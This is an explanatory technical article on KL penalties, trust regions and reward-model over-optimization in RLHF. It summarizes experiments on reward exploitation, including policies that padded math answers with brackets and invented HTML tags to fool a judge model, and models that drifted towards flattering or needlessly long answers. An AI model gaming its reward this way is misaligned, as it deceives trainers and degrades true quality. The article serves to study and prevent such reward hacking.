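TRPO's theorem has the same reward function on both sides of the inequality. If that function is the proxy reward, the theorem guarantees that the proxy reward will not fall, but the true reward still can. The trust region keeps the gradient estimate reliable but does not correct errors in the reward. In the earlier three-response example, where the exploit had the highest proxy reward, an ideal trust-region algorithm would move towards the exploit in small steps, each guaranteed to improve the proxy reward.

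The two kinds of failure also look different during training. The proxy reward keeps rising during reward exploitation, but when updates are too large for their data, it tends to become erratic or collapse, which shows trainers that something is wrong.

An experiment by Qi and colleagues shows how closely the trust region has to follow the policy that generated the batch. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. In systems like theirs, one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients, and the two give slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. Many implementations recompute the old probabilities with the gradient program and measure change from those, but runs that did this collapsed. When the researchers instead measured change from the probabilities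 used to generate the responses, their method reached nearly perfect accuracy, and switching only this detail back made it collapse again. If such a small mismatch matters, a reference policy from hundreds of updates ago cannot replace the old policy as the center of the trust region.

Limiting change from the old policy also works where there is no reference policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch using GRPO with a KL penalty towards the policy that generated the current batch. Without that penalty, and with a reward only at the end of each attempt, the error rate rose during training.

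*Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) notes that TRPO's guarantee of steady improvement generally does not hold when the trust region is around a policy other than the old one. The paper's method adds a second region around a different policy, but it keeps the region around the old policy and needs a separate proof that the combination preserves the guarantee.

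Zhang and Ba describe how KL regularization began as a way to enforce a trust region and keep training stable, then became a defense against reward exploitation in language models.

### The case for a trust region around the reference

A reward model is also an estimate from data, and it becomes unreliable on text unlike the text it learned from. In the simplest setup that Ziegler and colleagues used, people compared responses written by the original language model, and the researchers fitted the reward model to those comparisons. The original model was also the reference policy, so the reference policy had generated the responses the reward model learned from, just as the old policy generates the data for a gradient estimate. In some runs the researchers also adjusted $\beta$ continually to hold the divergence at a chosen value, which made the penalty act much like a trust region with a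 fixed radius.

The direction of the KL divergence helps prevent reward exploitation. TRPO averages the log-ratio over the old policy's actions, whereas the KL penalty averages it over the trained policy's responses. The penalty is therefore largest where the reward model had few training examples.

If this explanation is right, collecting fresh comparisons from the trained policy should widen the range of text on which the reward model is accurate. Ziegler and colleagues tried this by gathering human labels throughout training and refitting the reward model 19 times. On one summarization task, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's text. On the task of continuing stories cheerfully, people preferred the two policies equally often. The researchers suggest that the style tasks need very little data, so the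 first batch of labels may have been enough.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrained the reward model as the policy changed, and measured the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one. Tuning $\beta$ improved ordinary PPO's score on a gold reward model, but not enough to match the retrained version, so a better-chosen penalty did not replace correcting the reward model.

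But the reference may do more than mark where the reward model is valid. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) considered measuring the penalty from the previous model trained with reinforcement learning. It kept the supervised model as the reference after finding that its trained model had come to favor summaries that opened with a character's name and "reflects".

TRPO's proof doesn't carry over to this second kind of trust region. The proof bounds an error that comes only from reaching different states, while a reward model can be badly wrong about unfamiliar text and somewhat wrong about familiar text. The trust-region argument also depends on where the reward came from. It is strongest when people labeled the reference policy's own responses, and weaker when a ready-made reward model was fitted to other models' text. It doesn't apply to a verifier, because a verifier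 isn't trained on text.

### Both limits in one objective

Standard PPO training uses clipping to limit how far the policy moves from the old policy, and a separate KL penalty to limit how far it moves from the reference. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that this confines the policy to the overlap of two regions, and that the overlap shrinks as training moves away from the reference. Describing this as an overlap is somewhat misleading, because a large enough reward can outweigh the KL penalty, and clipping always leaves room around the latest policy. But the penalty does discourage responses that the reference rarely gives, even good ones.

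They propose a single objective with two penalties:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\right] - \beta\left(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\right)$$

Here $A$ is a response's reward minus the old policy's average reward for the same prompt, and $\alpha$ sets how the penalty is split between the two distances. He and colleagues prove that this split penalty equals a single KL penalty towards a blend of the two policies, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{old}}^{1-\alpha}$. If the reference gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10%, while the old policy gives each one 50% of the time, the blend at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 75% plain and 25% flattering.

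The best policy for each round multiplies this blend by $\exp(A/\beta)$ and rescales it. Training stops moving when the new policy equals the old one, and solving for that policy gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha\beta}\right)$$

This is the posterior from the Bayesian account, with $\alpha\beta$ in place of $\beta$, and it no longer depends on the old policy. If every round reaches its optimum and the reward scale stays fixed, the penalty towards the reference determines which policy training converges to, and the penalty towards the old policy affects how quickly it converges.

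Suppose the flattering answer has a proxy reward of 1 and the plain one 0. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, repeated rounds settle at 45% flattery, the same rate as with a reference penalty of 0.5 alone. With $\alpha = 0$, only the penalty to the old policy remains. Flattery then rises from 10% to 23% after one round, 45% after two and 69% after three, and it approaches 100% with more rounds, however large $\beta$ is.

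He and colleagues compared the combined penalty with standard PPO by training Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to give helpful answers. A larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, supplied the reward by scoring each answer from 1 to 10. They tested the new method, Dual-PPO, with and without clipping.

| Method | Weight on distance from the reference | Average reward | Win rate against the initial model | Win rate against standard PPO |
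|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.03 | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| Dual-PPO, no clipping | 0.006 | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Dual-PPO with clipping | 0.009 | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of combining the penalties. Both new versions penalized distance from the reference less than a third as heavily as standard PPO, used three times its learning rate, and made one pass over each batch instead of four. The most successful version put only a tenth of its penalty on the old policy and also used clipping to limit change. The model that supplied the reward also judged these win rates, so any successful exploit of that model would have counted as an improvement.

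The paper's main method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), has better evidence behind it. It samples responses from the old policy and fine-tunes the model to imitate them, giving more weight to responses that score well and less to those that are improbable under the reference policy. A different model, GPT-4-Turbo, judged the results on summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness. DAR's answers beat the initial model's 92.4% of the time on average, against 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. Most of its lead over GRPO came from summarization (98.3% against 83.0%), and the two were nearly level on harmlessness. DAR also led with a newer base model and a newer judge, at 82.6% against 76.7% for the best alternative.

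Part of that gain comes from the switch to weighted imitation. When He and colleagues optimized the same two-penalty objective with ordinary policy gradients, the reward collapsed during training. The methods are also hard to compare in their plots of reward against KL divergence, because they measured DAR's divergence with the blended penalty and the other methods' divergence from the reference alone.

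Varying $\alpha$ on the helpfulness task gives the most direct evidence that the two limits have different effects. At $\alpha = 0$, with a penalty towards the old policy but none towards the reference, the model exploited the reward with needlessly long answers, and 8% of its responses never reached an end marker. This agrees with the formula, in which nothing determines where the policy ends up once $\alpha$ is zero. But lowering $\alpha$ towards zero had already steadily raised both the scores and the length of the answers, so one cannot tell from the scores alone where useful improvement ended and exploitation began.

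## The KL term as a brake on over-optimization

Trainers can't see the true reward during a run. The proxy reward rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting it, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that over-optimization is hard to detect without labels for the kind of text the policy now writes. Practitioners therefore use the KL penalty as a brake, which lowers the reward more the further the policy moves from the kind of text the reward model learned from.

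### Why a reward model's errors grow

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* turns this reasoning into a formal argument. With unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's responses, fitting the reward model would find the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that have the lowest average error on such responses. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters with the lowest average error on the current policy's responses. Then by definition

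$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^*)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}$ is the average error on pairs of responses from the current policy $\pi$. The two sides are sure to be equal only while the policy is still the reference. More comparisons of the reference's responses can't close the gap, because $\theta^\circ$ is already the best fit that such data can give.

The argument depends on the reward model being too simple to match human preferences exactly. Suppose people like summaries better as they grow to 40 words and less after that, but the reward model can only add a fixed number of points per word. If the reference policy writes summaries of 20 to 30 words, the rule "longer is better" fits all the comparisons. The rule is wrong about a 100-word summary, and more comparisons of 20-to-30-word summaries wouldn't reveal the mistake. In theory, the argument wouldn't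 apply to a reward model that could represent the whole pattern, though with limited data such a model might still learn the wrong rule.

The paper shows the effect in a toy problem where the policy picks points on a plane and the reward model is a tiny neural network. The reward model ranked points accurately near the starting policy, but its accuracy soon fell as the policy moved away. The true reward improved at first, then worsened.

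The paper's remedy is to refit the reward model to the old comparisons, with more weight on pairs the current policy is more likely to write. In the toy problem, this produced a nearly optimal policy in three rounds. But the weights become extreme as the policy moves away. At the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, a pair of typical responses from the new policy would get a weight of about 500 million, so a few comparisons could largely determine the fit. For language models, the researchers therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 500 million into 1.02.

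Nearly equal weights can't correct much. In a single-run test, the researchers got about two-thirds of the method's gain over PPO by keeping the original reward model and moving only the reference policy for the KL penalty. The language-model results therefore support the distribution-shift argument less firmly than the toy problem does.

### Accuracy measured during training

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the decline directly in language models. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts, using a variant of GRPO and a proxy reward model of the same size. The proxy had been fitted to comparisons labeled by a larger gold reward model. During training, they measured how often the two reward models agreed on pairs of summaries from the current policy. As the KL divergence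 from the reference grew, agreement fell towards 50%, the rate expected by chance.

At its best point in training, the policy's summaries beat human-written ones 55.8% of the time according to the gold model, but by the end they won only 21.0% of the time. These runs had a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$, which was too weak to prevent this decline. At $\beta = 0.001$ the gold reward collapsed. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference but limited how much it could explore.

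Better reward models stayed accurate for longer. A Pythia 2.8B reward model started out about as accurate as the 1B one, but its accuracy declined more slowly. When the researchers trained the 1B reward model on five times as many comparisons and retuned $\beta$, its average accuracy over the run rose from 52.9% to 58.3%, and the policy's final win rate rose from 21.0% to 63.3%.

Agreement may also have fallen partly because training narrows the range of responses a policy gives. The two summaries in a pair become more alike and so harder to rank, even if the reward model is no worse than before. But the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising, so exploitation clearly played a part.

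A proxy can stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge whose scores estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and longer answers did not receive higher rewards. A KL penalty would have had no exploitation to prevent in this run, though the run was short.

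### Ensembles with a small penalty

Because a reward model may be wrong about unfamiliar text, trainers can also try to detect when its scores are unreliable. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fitted five reward models to the same comparisons with different random seeds. The models should mostly agree on text like their training data and disagree elsewhere. The researchers compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

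Suppose the five models give a familiar response scores of 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1.1, and a strange one scores of −1, 0, 1, 3 and 4. The strange response has the higher average, 1.4 against 1.0, so a policy trained on the average would learn to produce it. Both cautious rules favor the familiar response, because the strange one's lowest score is −1 and its average minus half the variance is about −0.3.

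The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and each reward model had 44 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model was used in place of human judgment. The researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers. With a single reward model, they needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimization, which significantly reduced performance. With either cautious rule, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of performance. Without any KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it.

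Later results for ensembles are mixed. Ono and colleagues retested the variance rule with three reward models. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the rule raised the final win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 26.9% to 38.3%. On summarization with Pythia 1B, the final win rate was 6.1%, worse than both ordinary training (21.0%) and the model before reinforcement learning (15.7%). Larger reward models in the ensemble didn't help. Ono and colleagues don't state the KL coefficient they used with the ensemble, so we can't tell from the retest whether Coste's combination fails. They also cite a 2024 finding by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles still allow exploitation when all their members make the same mistake.

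Ensembles also take extra memory and computation. To avoid this, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single reward model. In a related approach, Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move each response's score across the average for its prompt, then give less weight to the responses that would cross most easily. They do this because reinforcement learning makes responses that score above the average more probable and those below it less probable, so an error does the most damage when it puts a response on the wrong side.

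On summarization with Pythia 1B, this method raised the final win rate from 21.0% to 60.0%. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose reward model stayed more accurate, it made no difference. The method also kept the reward model more accurate than ordinary training did at the same KL divergence, so accuracy depends on the direction the policy moves as well as the distance. But at $\beta = 0.001$ the gold reward still collapsed. As in Coste's experiments, making the proxy harder to exploit allowed a smaller KL penalty but didn't remove the need for one.

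### Gradient regularization

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the penalty on distance altogether. Their method maximizes

$$J(\phi) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert \nabla J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla J$ measures how steeply the reward changes when the parameters change. It is large on the sides of a narrow peak and small on a broad hill, so the penalty steers training towards broad hills. The reference policy doesn't appear in the formula.

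Following this objective exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. The researchers approximate them with two ordinary gradients per batch. They compute the gradient $g$, shift the parameters by a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of it in the direction that lowers the reward, and compute a second gradient $g'$ there from the same responses. They then restore the original parameters and update them in the direction

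$$g + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g' - g)$$

In the math experiments, both $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were 0.001, so the formula reduces to $g'$ alone. The policy still follows the reward gradient, but the gradient is taken at a slightly worse point nearby. This adds little time, since the update grew from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

Their argument that this should keep the proxy accurate has three steps. Penalizing the gradient favors flat optima, where small changes to the parameters barely change the reward. At such optima, under some assumptions, small changes to the responses also barely change the reward. If the true reward is similar for similar responses, a proxy that scores two near-identical responses very differently must score at least one of them inaccurately.

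The last step comes with a formula. Suppose that for a share $P$ of response pairs, the two responses lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. If the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the reward model's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

$$2\left(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\right)^2 P$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. For example, a proxy gap of 3 implies that people prefer the higher-scoring response 95% of the time. If the true gap is at most 0.2, the true probability is at most 55%. When a tenth of all pairs are like this, the formula gives an excess error of at least 0.03.

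This shows that sharp peaks in the proxy are errors, but not that flat regions are accurate. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy could have a broad hill in the wrong place, in which case their method could even cause reward exploitation. A proxy whose score rises smoothly with answer length might be an example. They also acknowledge that the proof covers policies that choose points in a continuous space, whereas text is discrete. In math, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so similar responses needn't have similar true rewards.

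Experiments give the argument some support. In one summarization run, the size of the gradient and the reward model's error fell together. In another, strong gradient regularization reduced the error below its starting value. The policy had therefore moved to text that the reward model judged more accurately than the text it was trained on. The researchers didn't see a drop below the starting value with a KL penalty.

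But the method is sensitive to details that the theory doesn't cover. In single-run tests with Pythia 1B, the chosen version, which doesn't shift the input and output layers, reached a 58.4% win rate. Shifting all the parameters at the same strength gave 49.1%. Sampling fresh responses for the second gradient gave 49.3%, even though it is closer to the theory.

### The penalty with three kinds of reward

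Ackermann and colleagues compared training Qwen2.5 policies with no regularization, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularization. They took one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect. The AlpacaFarm figures in the table are win rates against the dataset's own answers, and the GSM8K figures are accuracy on grade-school math problems.

| Task and source of reward | Policy size | Before RL | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
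|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, judge model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, judge model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, rule-based | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
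| GSM8K, rule-based | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

On AlpacaFarm, the KL penalty added between 4 and 9 points. GPT-4.1 Nano labeled the comparisons for the reward model and judged the final answers. The researchers searched for the best strength of each penalty and stopped each run early based on its win rate on training prompts, so training too long doesn't fully explain the low scores without regularization.

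Gradient regularization did better still. At 1.5B, the researchers repeated the whole process three times, each time with a new starting policy and reward model. The KL penalty's win rates were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, and the table gives the middle repetition. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty every time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, so win rates differed much less between the two penalties than between repetitions.

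In the judge experiments on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored the correctness of the policy's responses from 1 to 5, given the problem and the correct answer. Unregularized policies learned to add many brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the judge's scores even though it had the correct answer, while true accuracy fell. The 1.5B policy ended at 1.9% accuracy without the KL penalty, far below where it started, and at 55.5% with it. For the 0.5B policy, the penalty added only 3.5 points, about as much as the unregularized results varied between runs.

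The KL penalty stopped helping when the reward was rule-based, with a program checking the answer. It lowered the 0.5B policy's score by 8 points and the 1.5B policy's by half a point. The coefficient, 0.05, came from the earlier experiments without further tuning, so a smaller one might have lowered the scores less.

The penalty probably caused the 8-point loss by slowing training. It barely changes the ideal policy, because a correct answer earns up to 2 points, and at $\beta = 0.05$ the Bayesian formula multiplies its odds by $e^{40}$. Slower training would hurt the 0.5B policy more because it had more to improve, starting from 3.0% accuracy compared with 37.5% for the other policy.

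The rule-based reward gave up to 2 points for correctness but up to 3 for formatting, and the unregularized 0.5B policy concentrated on formatting at the expense of accuracy. Gradient regularization produced slightly worse formatting but more correct answers. Some of gradient regularization's lead over the KL penalty in math may come from a higher learning rate, though the researchers also tried that rate without regularization.

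The 1.5B runs on GSM8K best isolate the effect of the reward. They used the same starting model, problems and KL coefficient, and differed only in how they checked correctness. The penalty raised accuracy by 54 points when the checker was a judge that the policy could fool, but lowered it by half a point when the checker was a program that it couldn't. Replacing the judge with the program improved accuracy more than adding the penalty did, since the penalized policy trained on the judge still finished 17 points behind the unpenalized policy trained on the program.

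## Whether the penalty improves the outcome or only stops the run sooner

A penalized run can end with a higher true reward than an unpenalized one. The penalty may steer training towards better responses, or it may just keep the policy close enough to the reference policy that exploitation hasn't yet done much harm. If only the second is true, trainers could get the same result by dropping the penalty and stopping the run sooner, and they would no longer need to run the reference model alongside the policy.

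Comparing penalized and unpenalized policies at the same KL distance from the reference shows whether the penalty improves the outcome or only stops the run sooner. Suppose an unpenalized run passes 20 nats on its way to 100, while a penalized run settles at 20 nats. If both policies have the same true reward at 20 nats, the penalty has only had the same effect as stopping the unpenalized run there. If the penalized policy has a higher true reward, the penalty has improved the outcome at that distance.

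A penalized run that reaches its optimum gets the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence from the reference. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy for some $\beta$, and let $D$ be its divergence. Any other policy at divergence $D$ has the same penalty, $\beta D$, so if its proxy reward were higher, it would also score higher on the full objective, and $\pi^*$ would not be optimal. But any extra proxy reward over other policies at that divergence could come from better responses or from more efficient exploitation, so this doesn't settle what happens to the true reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control "a last-resort hedge" because maximizing a faulty proxy within a smaller region limits the damage but doesn't fix the proxy.

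### Early measurements

Stiennon and colleagues plotted human preference against the amount of optimization, and the curve rises and then falls. Each point is a separate PPO run with its own $\beta$, so the curve shows how good the penalized policies were but not whether an unpenalized run would have passed through the same points.

Stiennon and colleagues also optimized summaries without reinforcement learning. They used best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. When best-of-n and PPO reached the same average proxy reward, people judged their summaries about equally good, but PPO had a larger KL divergence from the reference policy.

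The KL distance of best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank all possible responses by score, and let $u$ be the share of the reference's probability that lies at or below a given response. A single sample from the reference is equally likely to land at any $u$ between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples has density $nu^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ samples must all land below it. The divergence is then

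$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 responses and 10.0 nats for the best of 60,000, so the distance grows slowly with $n$.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If the reference has two equally likely responses, best-of-n can at most switch completely to the better one, which gives a KL divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.4 nats for $n = 10$ and keeps growing with $n$. The derivation above fails here because it treats $u$ as continuous, while a model with few likely responses often produces the same one twice. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is tiny for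 long responses and moderate $n$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives the formula as a bound.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. They explain this by assuming that training changes the policy only slightly. The KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, while the reward grows in direct proportion to the change because the initial policy was not already optimized for that reward, so reward grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. They conjecture that the line might be an upper limit on reward at each KL divergence.

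"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports runs with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and states that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the score by less than 0.1. A score difference of 0.1 means that people prefer one response to the other about 52.5% of the time. These runs show that training could work with almost no penalty, but the researchers didn't compare this weak penalty with a stronger one at the same divergence from the reference policy.

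### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the comparison directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the many measurements it needs, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project to supply the true reward. Coste and colleagues explain that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

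Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n. They set the KL coefficient to zero in all PPO runs except one set, in which they varied it. To make scores comparable, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's average was zero.

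One example from Gao and colleagues shows over-optimization on a single prompt, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 responses, the one with the highest score from the 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The top response of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. The gold model's scores can also be wrong. The top response of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which scored 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

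### Two laws and where they peak

Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward followed a smooth curve. Let $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Gao and colleagues fitted these two laws, each with its own constants $a$ and $b$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The best-of-n law, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, predicted the new scores well when tested up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning law fails very close to the start, where its slope becomes infinite.

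Setting the derivative of each law to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$ and has a height of $a^2/(4b)$. For reinforcement learning, $a - b\ln d - b = 0$, so the peak is at

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\,d_{\text{peak}}$$

The distance at which the gold reward peaks is very sensitive to the ratio $a/b$. The peak is at 55 nats when the ratio is 3 and at 148 nats when it is 3.5. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ was nearly the same for every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold reward dropped.

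Dividing each law by its peak removes the constants. If $x$ is the distance $d$ divided by its value at the peak, the gold reward is $x(2-x)$ of the maximum for best-of-n and $x(1-\ln x)$ for reinforcement learning. The table uses these expressions to show how much gold reward a run loses by stopping before or after the peak.

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of peak gold reward, best-of-n | Share of peak gold reward, reinforcement learning |
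|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | below zero | 0% |

Both curves are fairly flat near the top, and overshooting by a given factor costs more than undershooting by it.

Gao and colleagues suggest a separate cause for each term of the laws. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise of the same variance, selecting for high proxy scores selects equally for both, so each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of gold reward. Such noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy, which affects $a$, but it can't make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall, and most of $b$, to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

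Policy size made surprisingly little difference to overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. The experiments covered only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, as Stiennon and colleagues had found. Best-of-n always samples from the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the previous step's policy, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Beirami's correction would only widen this gap, since the formula can overstate best-of-n's KL but never understate it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward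 instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO eventually peaked at a higher gold reward. They therefore advise against using KL to compare how far different methods have optimized. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either reward, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behavior while adding very little KL.

### What happened when they varied the penalty

To test the penalty, Gao and colleagues trained the 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several KL coefficients. At a given KL distance, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones, as the theory predicts, but no measurable advantage in gold reward. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference. With a stronger penalty, the policy stopped moving away sooner, so the gold reward leveled off sooner too. The researchers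 compare this effect to early stopping.

In this experiment, all the extra proxy reward gained with the penalty came from exploitation. At the same KL distance from the reference policy, the gap between proxy and gold reward was larger with the penalty than without it, so Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other runs.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports "some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". Its experiments mostly used default PPO settings and tested the penalty with one policy size and one proxy size. The result is strong evidence that a KL penalty doesn't automatically increase the true reward reached at a given KL distance from the initial policy, but much weaker evidence that it never can.

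Even "unpenalized" PPO limits how much the policy can change from the old policy, which Gao and colleagues describe as an implicit KL penalty. This limit also makes the distance from the initial policy grow much more slowly. It seemed to them to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty towards the initial policy, and they write that they don't know why. Their experiment therefore compared PPO with only the implicit penalty to PPO with both penalties.

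### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the policy on preference pairs. Rearranging the closed-form formula for the optimal policy gives the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. DPO uses this expression in place of a reward model's score and trains the policy to make it higher for the responses that people preferred.

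Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for over-optimization in DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose with KL distance and then fell. Runs with a small $\beta$ often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and got worse during the rest of it. Over-optimization was milder in the largest model than in the smallest, and milder with IPO than with the other two methods.

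Gao's law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of Gao's best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a curve that rises and then falls with distance more than they support the particular formula with the logarithm.

Experiments with DPO don't show whether a penalty towards the reference does more than early stopping, because $\beta$ is part of the expression DPO trains, which leaves no unpenalized version to compare with. DPO also doesn't restrain the policy in the way a penalty in reinforcement learning does. Suppose one person prefers response 1 to response 2, another prefers 2 to 1, and nobody has compared either with response 3. If the reference gives the first two equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability.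 The policy could give each of them 50%, or it could give almost all the probability to response 3 and split the rest equally, and the loss would be the same. In reinforcement learning, the policy would generate response 3 during training and be penalized if the reference rarely generated it. DPO trains only on the responses in its dataset, so it applies no such penalty. Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences missing from the data in a small artificial task.

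### Reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues found a version of the penalty that did raise the curve of gold reward against KL distance from the initial model. Every 200 gradient steps, they replaced the reference policy with the current policy and continued training with the penalty measured from there, which is called a reference reset. They tested this on the Reddit summarization task, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model for both the preference labels and the final evaluation. For Pythia 1B, the results with resets lay above those for every fixed $\beta$ they tried.

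The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to human-written ones. Both GRPO columns use a KL penalty.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
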